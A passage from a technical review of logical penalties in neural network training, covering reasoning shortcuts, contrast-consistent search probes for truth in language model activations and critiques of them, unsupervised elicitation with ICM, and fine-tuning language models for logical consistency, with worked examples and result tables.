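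It also requires an input that can be divided into objects. Two digits on separate images are easy to separate, but in a street scene another system has to locate the pedestrians and traffic lights, and that system can make mistakes.

### Keeping the network uncertain

The entropy term from the digit and driving experiments takes little compute and discourages solutions that use only three digits, but it does not guarantee that the additional values are correct. On its own, it raised the concept score of Logic Tensor Networks to 53.9 but lowered their label score from 98 to 82. It did not help the semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues argue that the learned weights from the missing-6 experiment have a similar limitation, because they spread probability over all concepts that satisfy the rule, including the wrong ones.

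A more modest aim is to make the network uncertain about exactly the concepts that the labels don't determine. A method called bears trains several networks, often five to ten, pushes them toward different readings that all fit the labels, and averages their predictions. If one network reads the XOR bits correctly and another reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the average gives "both bits are 1" a probability of 0 for 01 and 10, where both networks are right, and 0.5 for 00 and 11, where the second network is wrong.

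Users then know not to rely on those concepts and can see which ones are most worth labelling, but the shortcut remains. The method also requires training several networks, while the neurosymbolic diffusion models mentioned earlier need only one. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues summarize, the diffusion models matched or exceeded bears in recognizing concepts off-distribution.

### Checking for shortcuts

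Developers can look for shortcuts before training. A program called countrss turns the conditions on α into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. It assumes the network processes each object separately, because the calculation would otherwise be far too large. A newer method checks whether the constraints permit only one reading, without counting the alternatives. Both require information about which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, which may be missing if nobody has labelled the concepts.

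The clearest test for a shortcut is to check the trained network's concepts against a small set of concept labels. Without concept labels, one can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If the networks fit the task labels perfectly but disagree about the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

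In their 2026 comparison of remedies, Marconato and colleagues conclude that the most effective ones also require the most resources, and that no single remedy works best everywhere. Concept labels removed all shortcuts on the simpler benchmarks, but no remedy tested on the driving scenes, including concept labels, removed them all there. Researchers have not yet found a reliable remedy that needs few extra labels.

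## A negation rule imposed on language model activations

Reasoning shortcuts can arise even when a network has labels to learn from. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels, so its whole training loss is a logical penalty, based on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, even when the text it writes is false.

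The method trains a probe, a small classifier, on a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The language model itself stays the same, whereas other logical penalties change the model's own answers.

### How the probe learns without labels

Training has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
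2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train the probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the text is true, using a weighted sum and a logistic function.

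If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the consistency term is 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.09. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a consistency term of 0 and a confidence term of 0.25, while one that always answers 0 has a consistency term of 1 and a confidence term of 0. Both terms are 0 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. The semantic loss for the rule that exactly one of two statements is true has the same minimum.

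Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has to satisfy this rule, while few other features in a language model are likely to. A probe that satisfies it should therefore have found truth, or something close to it. The loss doesn't determine which answer means "true", since a probe with zero loss still has zero loss when all its answers are reversed. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

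Tests of CCS covered ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also transferred to new kinds of questions. CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, about the same as those trained and tested on the same dataset.

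Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, UnifiedQA behaved similarly when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be such a feature, with a value of 0 or 1 for each question, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

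consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The feature could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer 600 yes-or-no training questions, and each can have zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain, using a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 the same way as those near 0. Suppose a probe gives a pair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, at 0.01 each. The same change can be made for any selection of questions, so for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

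These theorems show that the alternatives exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. The probe that training finds depends on the activations, the prompt and the optimizer, and the rule gives no reason to expect that probe to track truth.

### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and they trained each type of probe with 50 random seeds. With ordinary prompts, CCS was highly accurate.

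They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a language model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

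In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the text in question, but almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were still present in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes trained without labels may not have represented Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, those probes could have been detecting whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

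The disagreement is partly about how many features behave like truth. Burns argued that there would be only a few, so researchers could list them all and work out which was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

### How an irrelevant word can look like truth

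"Banana" can satisfy a rule about negation even though the word appears in both texts of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains that this is possible because a model can also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana".

Suppose in one direction of the activations, changing the answer from "negative" to "positive" adds 3 in the "Banana" prompts but 1 in the "Shed" prompts. The average difference is 2, and the normalization in step 3 removes it. This leaves a difference of +1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair. The two texts in each pair now have opposite values, as the rule requires, but the sign of the difference depends only on the added word.

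Laurito and colleagues address this with cluster normalization, which groups similar pairs and then subtracts the averages within each group. If "Banana" and "Shed" end up in separate groups, subtracting 3 from one group and 1 from the other leaves nothing for the probe to detect. The grouping uses the average of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel out whatever makes one true and the other false.

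They tested it on Mistral-7B, a smaller language model, with similar distractions. The table also includes a method that uses the top principal component, the direction in which the differences between paired texts vary most:

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
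| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues generally found that distractions had a weaker effect than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, and they could not reproduce the result about companies with any of the three models they tried.

Cluster normalization did not make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a dataset of common misconceptions, introducing the answers as those of a careful professor raised CCS accuracy from 66% to 76%. With cluster normalization, accuracy rose from 65% to 76%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

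Cluster normalization also brought no appreciable improvement in a later test. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a professor's answer to maths problems, and this answer agreed at random with either the correct or the incorrect solution. One possible reason for the failure is that each prompt mentioned a different number, so the pairs may not have formed the two neat groups that they form with "Banana" and "Shed".

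### How much does the logical term add?

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, two simpler methods without a consistency term were almost as accurate as CCS. CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 70.1% for splitting the examples along the top principal component and 70.2% for looking for a direction with two clear clusters. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal component method gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and concluded that the consistency condition has little effect.

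But the simpler methods still use the negation rule indirectly, because they use the difference between the two texts in a pair. A direction with values of 2 and −2 for the two texts has a difference of 4, while one with values of 2 and 2 has a difference of 0. Laurito and colleagues show that the variance of this difference rewards both large values and opposite signs, much like the two terms of CCS. Building the contrast pairs therefore achieves much of what the penalty is meant to enforce.

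Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the terms separately. They trained probes on the language model Llama-2-7b with 30 random seeds, using five datasets on which CCS worked well:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
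| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

On its own, the term that expresses the negation rule was far less useful than the term that rewards confidence. Adding it to the confidence term made little difference except on IMDb.

Schouten and Bloem explain this by the directions the probes found. In a direction where the activations hardly vary, all the probabilities are close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 regardless of the texts' content. The consistency term is then nearly zero, but the probe has learned nothing. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and contrast pairs usually make truth one of these directions.

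The most variable direction doesn't always represent truth, however. When Schouten and Bloem used activations from the full stop after the answer, the top principal component was only 51% to 56% accurate on the comparison, city and Amazon datasets, while CCS was 92% to 98% accurate. The second component represented truth for two of these datasets, and the fourth did for the other. Consistency may help to choose among prominent directions, although they did not test the CCS loss terms separately at this token.

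They concluded that consistency should be measured relative to how much the activations vary in a given direction. The problem then has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point, and solving it produces a ranked list of directions. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the top direction represented whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best CCS probe. A ranked list makes it easier to examine alternatives, as Burns suggested, but people still have to decide which direction represents truth.

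A probe trained on "Yes" and "No" endings should also follow the negation rule when "not" appears inside the sentence, treating "the claim is true. Yes" like "the claim is not true. No". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) tested this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, using pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 language models. As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless string of letters. Scores fell for models that had represented the two kinds of statement consistently, but not for the others, so the probe's scores for some models did not depend on the negation itself.

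### Fine-tuning on labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used logical consistency to label examples for fine-tuning. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, gives a complete set of labels the score

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the language model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to the rules, which are simple. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, B can't be better than A.

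The search for labels goes as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises. If it falls, usually reject the label, and do so more strictly as the search continues.
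5. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Step 3 is there because many contradictions remained even when the score penalized them. So the soft penalty wasn't enough to make the labels consistent, even without testing on new data.

Mutual predictability is needed to choose among the labellings that the rule permits. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rule permits four of the 16 ways to label them true or false. The model's understanding of "harmless" then favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless.

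These are the accuracies on new examples for Llama 3 models fine-tuned on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The last column uses correct labels for the first two tasks and ordinary human judgements for the third:

| Task | CCS probe | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
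| Choosing the better response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS figures are for the best layer, chosen using the labels. But ICM also changes the whole model, while CCS trains only a linear probe, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the difference.

Removing the logical rules reduced accuracy only moderately on common misconceptions. When the model compared responses, however, the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues therefore consider mutual predictability the more important term and think the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse. This is almost the reverse of the original argument for CCS, that the logical rule would identify truth.

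Evidence also suggests that agreement among labels matters apart from their accuracy. When Wen and colleagues instead gave the model examples with randomly placed errors, it performed worse, even though the labels were equally accurate overall. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern when models predict the opinions of people in different countries, though the method produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and a decline for Brazil. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical link between coherence and a preference for answers with a short description, which aren't necessarily true.

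ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that simpler methods could recover 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on about 2,000 correctly labeled examples. This no longer held with about 30,000. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new that its existing knowledge can't replace.

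### When something else is more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested whether these methods work when truth is not the most prominent feature. On the maths problems that included a professor's opinion, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution had much less effect. With political statements, nearly every method followed the speaker's political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

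Most methods were also poor at distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or all of the training examples were safe. Many methods were about as confident about political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer, as about maths. This is unsurprising for CCS, because its confidence term rewards certainty about every pair.

Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and an ordinary loss on labelled examples from an easier task (comparing the sizes of numbers). This combination is close to how soft penalties are usually used, and it sometimes helped, but not reliably. They did not test fine-tuning, but did test a prompting method whose labels are about as accurate as ICM's, and it also had trouble with distracting features.

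## Fine-tuning language models with logical losses

A CCS probe leaves the language model unchanged. To make the model's own answers follow a rule, researchers can fine-tune it with a logical loss. The semantic loss needs little adaptation because it requires a probability for each statement in the rule, which a language model provides when prompted with a yes-or-no question.

### Questions about a daffodil

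Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrate the method with the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". A training step has four parts:

1. Ask the model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and "Is a daffodil mortal?" in separate prompts.
2. After each question, read off the probability that the next token is "Yes".
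3. Compute the semantic loss of the rule from the two probabilities.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for "flower" and 0.4 for "mortal". The four possible pairs of answers are:

| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Obeys the rule | Obeys the rule and agrees that it is a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.36 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 0.54 | no | no |
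| no | yes | 0.04 | yes | no |
| no | no | 0.06 | yes | no |

The rule holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is −log 0.46, or about 0.78. The model could reduce this loss by assigning a lower probability to daffodils being flowers, which would satisfy the rule vacuously. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by joining the known fact to the rule with "and". Then only the first row satisfies the formula, so the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02, and training raises the probabilities of both the fact and the rule's conclusion.

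*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* measures a formula's information content by the share of assignments it permits. The implication permits three of four assignments, so it contains only 0.415 bits. Adding the known fact leaves one permitted assignment and raises the total to 2 bits.

The stronger formula also reduces the penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. Since −log(0.9 × 0.4) equals −log 0.9 − log 0.4, the loss is the same as for two questions that both have the label "Yes". The rule has in effect produced a label for "mortal" that the training data lacked. If the known fact is negative, such as "a daffodil is not a bird", the rule does not determine its conclusion, and the loss only trains the model not to answer "Yes" when asked whether a daffodil is a bird.

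### From seven entities to 85

The 2024 study fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities: an adder, an albatross, an ant, an ape, a computer, a cypress and a daffodil. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other entities, nearly all animals or plants.

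Of the training facts, 796 appear as the condition of some rule and 276 appear only as conclusions. In the main experiment, the model received labels for the first group alone and had to work out the conclusions from the rules. In other experiments it received labels for a random share of all the facts. Consistency here is the share of rules that the model's answers obey, and F1 measures whether the answers are correct:

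| Labelled facts | Consistency, ordinary fine-tuning | Consistency, logical loss | F1, ordinary fine-tuning | F1, logical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions only (796 facts) | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Before fine-tuning, the model had a consistency of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.81. Ordinary fine-tuning on the conditions made the model much worse. About 90% of the facts in the collection are false, and the model learned to call nearly everything false.

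The first and last rows involve almost the same number of labels, since 75% of 1,072 is 804, but the random sample included some of the conclusions. Ordinary fine-tuning then matched the logical loss on consistency and had a slightly higher F1 score. So the logical loss was valuable when none of the conclusions were labelled, but added little once most of the labels were available.

Because the loss amounts to labelling the conclusions, a third method would be useful in the table: ordinary fine-tuning on labels derived by applying the rules to the known facts. Calanzone and colleagues did not report results for this method, which might have closed most of the gap in the first row.

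They did compare their method with ConCoRD, which enforces consistency at prediction time. ConCoRD uses a second language model to predict which answers support or contradict each other, then runs a solver that changes some answers to reduce the conflicts. ConCoRD scored 0.91 on both measures. The setup favours the logical loss, which used the correct rules during training, while ConCoRD had to infer the relations between statements. Fine-tuning took 2,124 seconds, but answering all the questions then took 2,405 seconds, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD, so fine-tuning takes less total time after two passes through the questions.

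### Old rules, new entities

Most of the rules for the 85 test entities had already appeared in the fine-tuning data with other entities' names. BeliefBank has 2,224 general rules, such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal", and Calanzone and colleagues filled in the name of each entity. This gave 14,005 concrete rules for the seven training entities and 169,913 for the 85 test entities, or about 2,000 per entity in both cases. At most about 223 of the general rules can have been missing from training, so training covered at least 89% of the rules for a typical test entity.

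The learned rules therefore generalized to new entities. A model that had learned "flowers are mortal" from a daffodil also applied the rule to tulips and peonies. Calanzone and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between the entities. No experiment withheld a group of rules from training to see whether the model would follow those too.

The consistency score also needs some care. It is

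1 − (broken rules) / (rules whose condition the model accepts)

so it ignores every rule whose condition the model rejects. This has the advantage of giving no credit for vacuous satisfaction. But a model that accepted the conditions of only 20 out of 2,000 rules, and drew the right conclusion in those 20 cases, would score 1.00, and the score would not reveal that it had rejected many true conditions. The 0.72 for ordinary fine-tuning is hard to interpret for this reason, since a model that calls nearly everything false leaves few rules to count.

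The score also doesn't depend on whether an accepted condition is true, so answering "yes" to both "Is a daffodil a bird?" and "Can a daffodil fly?" counts as consistent. The model trained with the logical loss had F1 scores of 0.79 for conditions and 0.98 for conclusions, so its high consistency probably did not come from rejecting most conditions or from making mistakes that were consistent with each other.

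### Larger models and more rules

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari extended the experiment to more kinds of rule and to Llama 2, Meta's family of general-purpose language models. They fine-tuned three copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. They trained one only on the negation rule, that exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" is true. They trained another only on implications with the known fact added, and the third on a single formula that joined both.

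They tested all three on the same 85 entities. The implication column below counts the rules whose condition is actually true. The reverse column concerns the contrapositive, such as "if a daffodil is not mortal, then it is not a flower":

| Model | Facts (F1) | Implication | Negation | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
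| 7B, negation loss | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 7B, implication loss | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 7B, combined loss | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

After training with the implication loss, the model answered questions about facts and implications almost perfectly, but its negation consistency fell from 0.34 to 0.01. It gave "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" the same answer nearly every time. The model had learned which properties go with which entities, and apparently ignored the word "not". Learning one logical rule thoroughly did not give the model a general grasp of logic, and it made the model worse at negation.

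The combined loss had the best balance, and a model trained with it was more consistent on average than one ten times its size. Results were similar for a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose negation consistency rose from 0.42 to 0.80. But adding negation lowered the F1 score for facts from 0.98 to 0.75.

The reverse score of 0.84 shows only that the reverse implication carried over to entities outside the seven used in training, not that the model succeeded on a new form of the rule. Although no training formula contained the contrapositive, the combined formula covers both statements and both of their negations, and any set of answers that satisfies it also satisfies the contrapositive. The training loss therefore already required the reverse implication for the seven training entities.

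The ordinary fine-tuning result is a weak baseline. That model scored only 0.14 on the facts in its own training set, down from 0.29 before fine-tuning, although it had received labels for conclusions as well as conditions. Macaw had learned such facts easily. Something probably went wrong in training, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.98 is weak evidence about the merits of the logical loss.

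### A rule tied to two answer words

All these scores are averages over four prompts, which asked for "true" or "false", "yes" or "no", "correct" or "incorrect", and "right" or "wrong". Fine-tuning used two of them, apparently the first two. The separate results for negation are much more informative than the averages:

| Fine-tuning | True/false | Yes/no | Correct/incorrect | Right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
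| None | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Negation loss | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Implication loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Combined loss | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

With the negation loss alone, the model followed the rule almost perfectly for the answer words used in training and almost never for the others, so its average of 0.48 describes neither case. It also did not learn which statements were true. Its F1 score for facts with the first two prompts was 0.44, compared with about 0.4 before fine-tuning.

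The model probably learned to accept ordinary statements and reject those containing "not". On another dataset, where no statement was false, it answered "yes" 2,538 times and never "no". The negation rule permits this strategy, as it permits a CCS probe to follow any yes-or-no feature.

The combined loss did much better with the new answer words. Because this loss includes known facts, the model could not satisfy it by accepting every statement and had to use both a statement's content and the negation. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the effect of a logical loss can persist when the prompt changes, although the change was small.

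The reverse score of the model trained on implications is less trustworthy. It was 0.07 with each of the first two prompts and 0.96 with each of the other two. Yet with all four prompts, the model had an F1 score of at least 98% on the facts and almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Such a model should get roughly the same reverse score every time. How the evaluation program parsed the answers may have affected the result, so the average of 0.52 is poor evidence in either direction.

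### Other sources of facts

Calanzone and colleagues then tried two other datasets. They built the first from the knowledge base ConceptNet, trained on properties of six broad categories (human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat), and tested on 432 narrower ones that should inherit those properties. The combined loss raised the F1 score for facts from 0.21 to 0.72 and implication consistency from 0.41 to 0.80, but reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. This again shows transfer to new entities, this time subtypes of the ones in training.

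The other dataset, EntailmentBank, is a better candidate for an off-distribution test, since the models had learned only from BeliefBank. It contains short scientific arguments. One starts from "the ice melts" and "phase changes do not change mass" and concludes that the mass of the ice will not change. With the implication loss, consistency was 0.98 at every depth of argument from one to five, while the original model's consistency fell from 0.87 to 0.63 as depth increased.

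However, every statement in this test is true, so a model that always answers "yes" obeys every rule. With the yes-or-no prompt, the model with the implication loss answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and gave invalid answers to the other 78. It may have correctly classified the statements as true, or it may have defaulted to "yes" on unfamiliar material. The test can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it includes no false statements. The original model's score was also low partly because of invalid answers rather than logical errors, since 1,441 of its answers to that prompt were invalid.

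The model trained with the combined loss used both answers. Its consistency was about 0.69 at every depth, lower than the original model's for shallow arguments and higher for deep ones. The study therefore does not show that the rules hold on data from a different source.

### Rules about probabilities, and longer chains

In 2019, before the semantic loss experiments, Tao Li, Vivek Gupta and colleagues proposed logical losses for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A model may predict that sentence A contradicts sentence B but not that B contradicts A, even if it is accurate on most individual pairs. Li and colleagues used fuzzy logic to turn requirements, such as that contradiction hold in both directions, into penalties. Calanzone and colleagues took their consistency score from this work. The same rules apply to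 any pair of sentences, so testing on new pairs shows whether a model follows them on new inputs, but doesn't test it on new rules.

Nafar and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of transfer. In their dataset RuleTaker-pro, each problem comes with its own rules. One problem might include the rule that big people are "usually" green, which has a probability of 0.9, while another replaces "usually" with "seldom", which lowers the probability to 0.15. The model therefore has to read the rule to answer, and it learns from the penalty only how to combine the probabilities.

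They trained on chains with a limited number of reasoning steps and tested on longer ones. This table gives the share of answers within one percentage point of the correct probability, for problems with five steps:

| Longest chain in training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 24.9% | 23.3% |
| 2 steps | 26.7% | 30.4% |
| 3 steps | 14.7% | 33.4% |
| 5 steps | 28.2% | 31.4% |

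The penalty helped in three of the four cases, including two where the test chains were longer than any in training. The largest gain is partly due to a strange baseline, since without the penalty the model trained on three steps did worse than the one trained on one step. Even with the penalty, two thirds of the answers were wrong by this measure. The study therefore shows modest transfer to longer chains and to rules with new content, though the logical form of the rules stayed the same.

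An older dataset, RuleBERT, shows why the rules in a test need to vary. It uses about 100 rules with fixed probabilities. When Nafar and colleagues deleted the rules from the text, accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. On one-step problems, the accuracy of a model trained on chains of up to four steps rose from 70.7% to 83.6%. The model had evidently memorized the rules and didn't need them in the text. BeliefBank has the same weakness, because a model can do well by memorizing facts such as "flowers are mortal".

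Nafar and colleagues also trained models on RuleTaker-pro before fine-tuning them on RuleBERT. For models fine-tuned on chains of up to two steps, accuracy averaged over problems with two to five steps rose from 75% to 85% when the first stage included the penalty, but fell to 73% when it used the same data without the penalty. For models fine-tuned on longer chains, the extra data helped about as much without the penalty as with it, or slightly more. Only one of the three settings therefore gives evidence that the penalty's benefit transfers to a new dataset, and the models were also trained on that dataset.

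### The same question in other words

The semantic loss treats equivalent formulas alike, but a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the statements in them.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured how consistently models without special training for it answer logically related versions of a question. They wrote 350 basic questions and four variations on each. For example, one question states that it is raining and that rain always makes the ground wet, then asks whether the ground is wet. One variation replaced the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Others added a double negation, asked the opposite question or used the passive voice. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers all five versions correctly.

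In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3%. If its errors had been independent and equally common in all versions, it would have been consistent on about 95%. It got 98.7% of pairs correct when the change was to the passive voice, but only 72.4% when it was to the contrapositive. The model was therefore much more sensitive to logical changes than to changes in wording alone.

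Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its consistency to 85.4%, and o4-mini, a model designed for such reasoning, reached 96.9%. But extra reasoning left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. It correctly answered far more questions with several negations, while wrongly replying "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". Although these results don't involve logical penalties, they give a standard for judging them, because the original question and its contrapositive follow from the same rule, and high accuracy on one is weak evidence of high accuracy on the other.

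Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, used a similar test on models that they had trained. The 1,500 training problems contained only rules of the form "if A then B". The test problems had the same logic in forms that were absent from training:

- "not A, or B" instead of "if A then B"
- double negations
- rewordings by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A, or not B"
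- a random mixture of these from one reasoning step to the next

Their method, LoGIST, converts each problem into a decision diagram, a chart that branches on one fact at a time until it reaches "true" or "false". If the facts always come in the same order, equivalent formulas have identical diagrams. A small network turns the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model can use at several of its layers as it processes the problem.

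The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns give the share of problems on which the answer changed between the familiar form and the mixture:

| Training method | Accuracy, familiar form | Accuracy, mixture | Accuracy, mixture, with LoGIST | Changed answers | Changed answers, with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 68.3% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
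| Rewards (PPO) | 71.0% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 30.6% | 13.9% |
| Rewards (GRPO) | 70.2% | 62.7% | 66.8% | 37.1% | 16.6% |

Ordinary training on "if-then" problems transferred only partly. Accuracy on the mixture was 5 to 9 percentage points lower, and up to 37% of the answers changed. LoGIST more than halved these changes for the two methods that use rewards, but improved accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. Accuracy can improve less than consistency because a model can be consistently wrong.

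Of the fine-tuning studies here, this one tests new logical forms most directly, and LoGIST partly passes the test. But LoGIST isn't a soft penalty. When the model answers the test questions, it receives information derived from the diagram, and that information is the same for every equivalent form. Some of the consistency therefore comes from the input rather than from changes that training made to the language model's parameters.

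When Liu and colleagues described the diagram in words in the prompt, the share of changed answers rose from 19.0% to 21.3%, so the numerical encoding matters, not just the diagram. LoGIST also improved accuracy on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts, from 62.1% to 65.0% with GRPO. The encoder was trained only on artificial problems, so this is some evidence of transfer to another source, although the language model had been trained on FOLIO.

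### The rule penalty inside ordinary training

Language models learn many rules without a separate penalty. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, shows that the standard loss for predicting the next token already contains one. Let p(y) be the probability of the correct token and p(S) the total probability of all the tokens that a rule allows at that point. Then

−log p(y) = −log p(S) − log( p(y) / p(S) )

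The first term on the right is the semantic loss of the rule "the next token is allowed". The second measures how well the model chooses among the allowed tokens.

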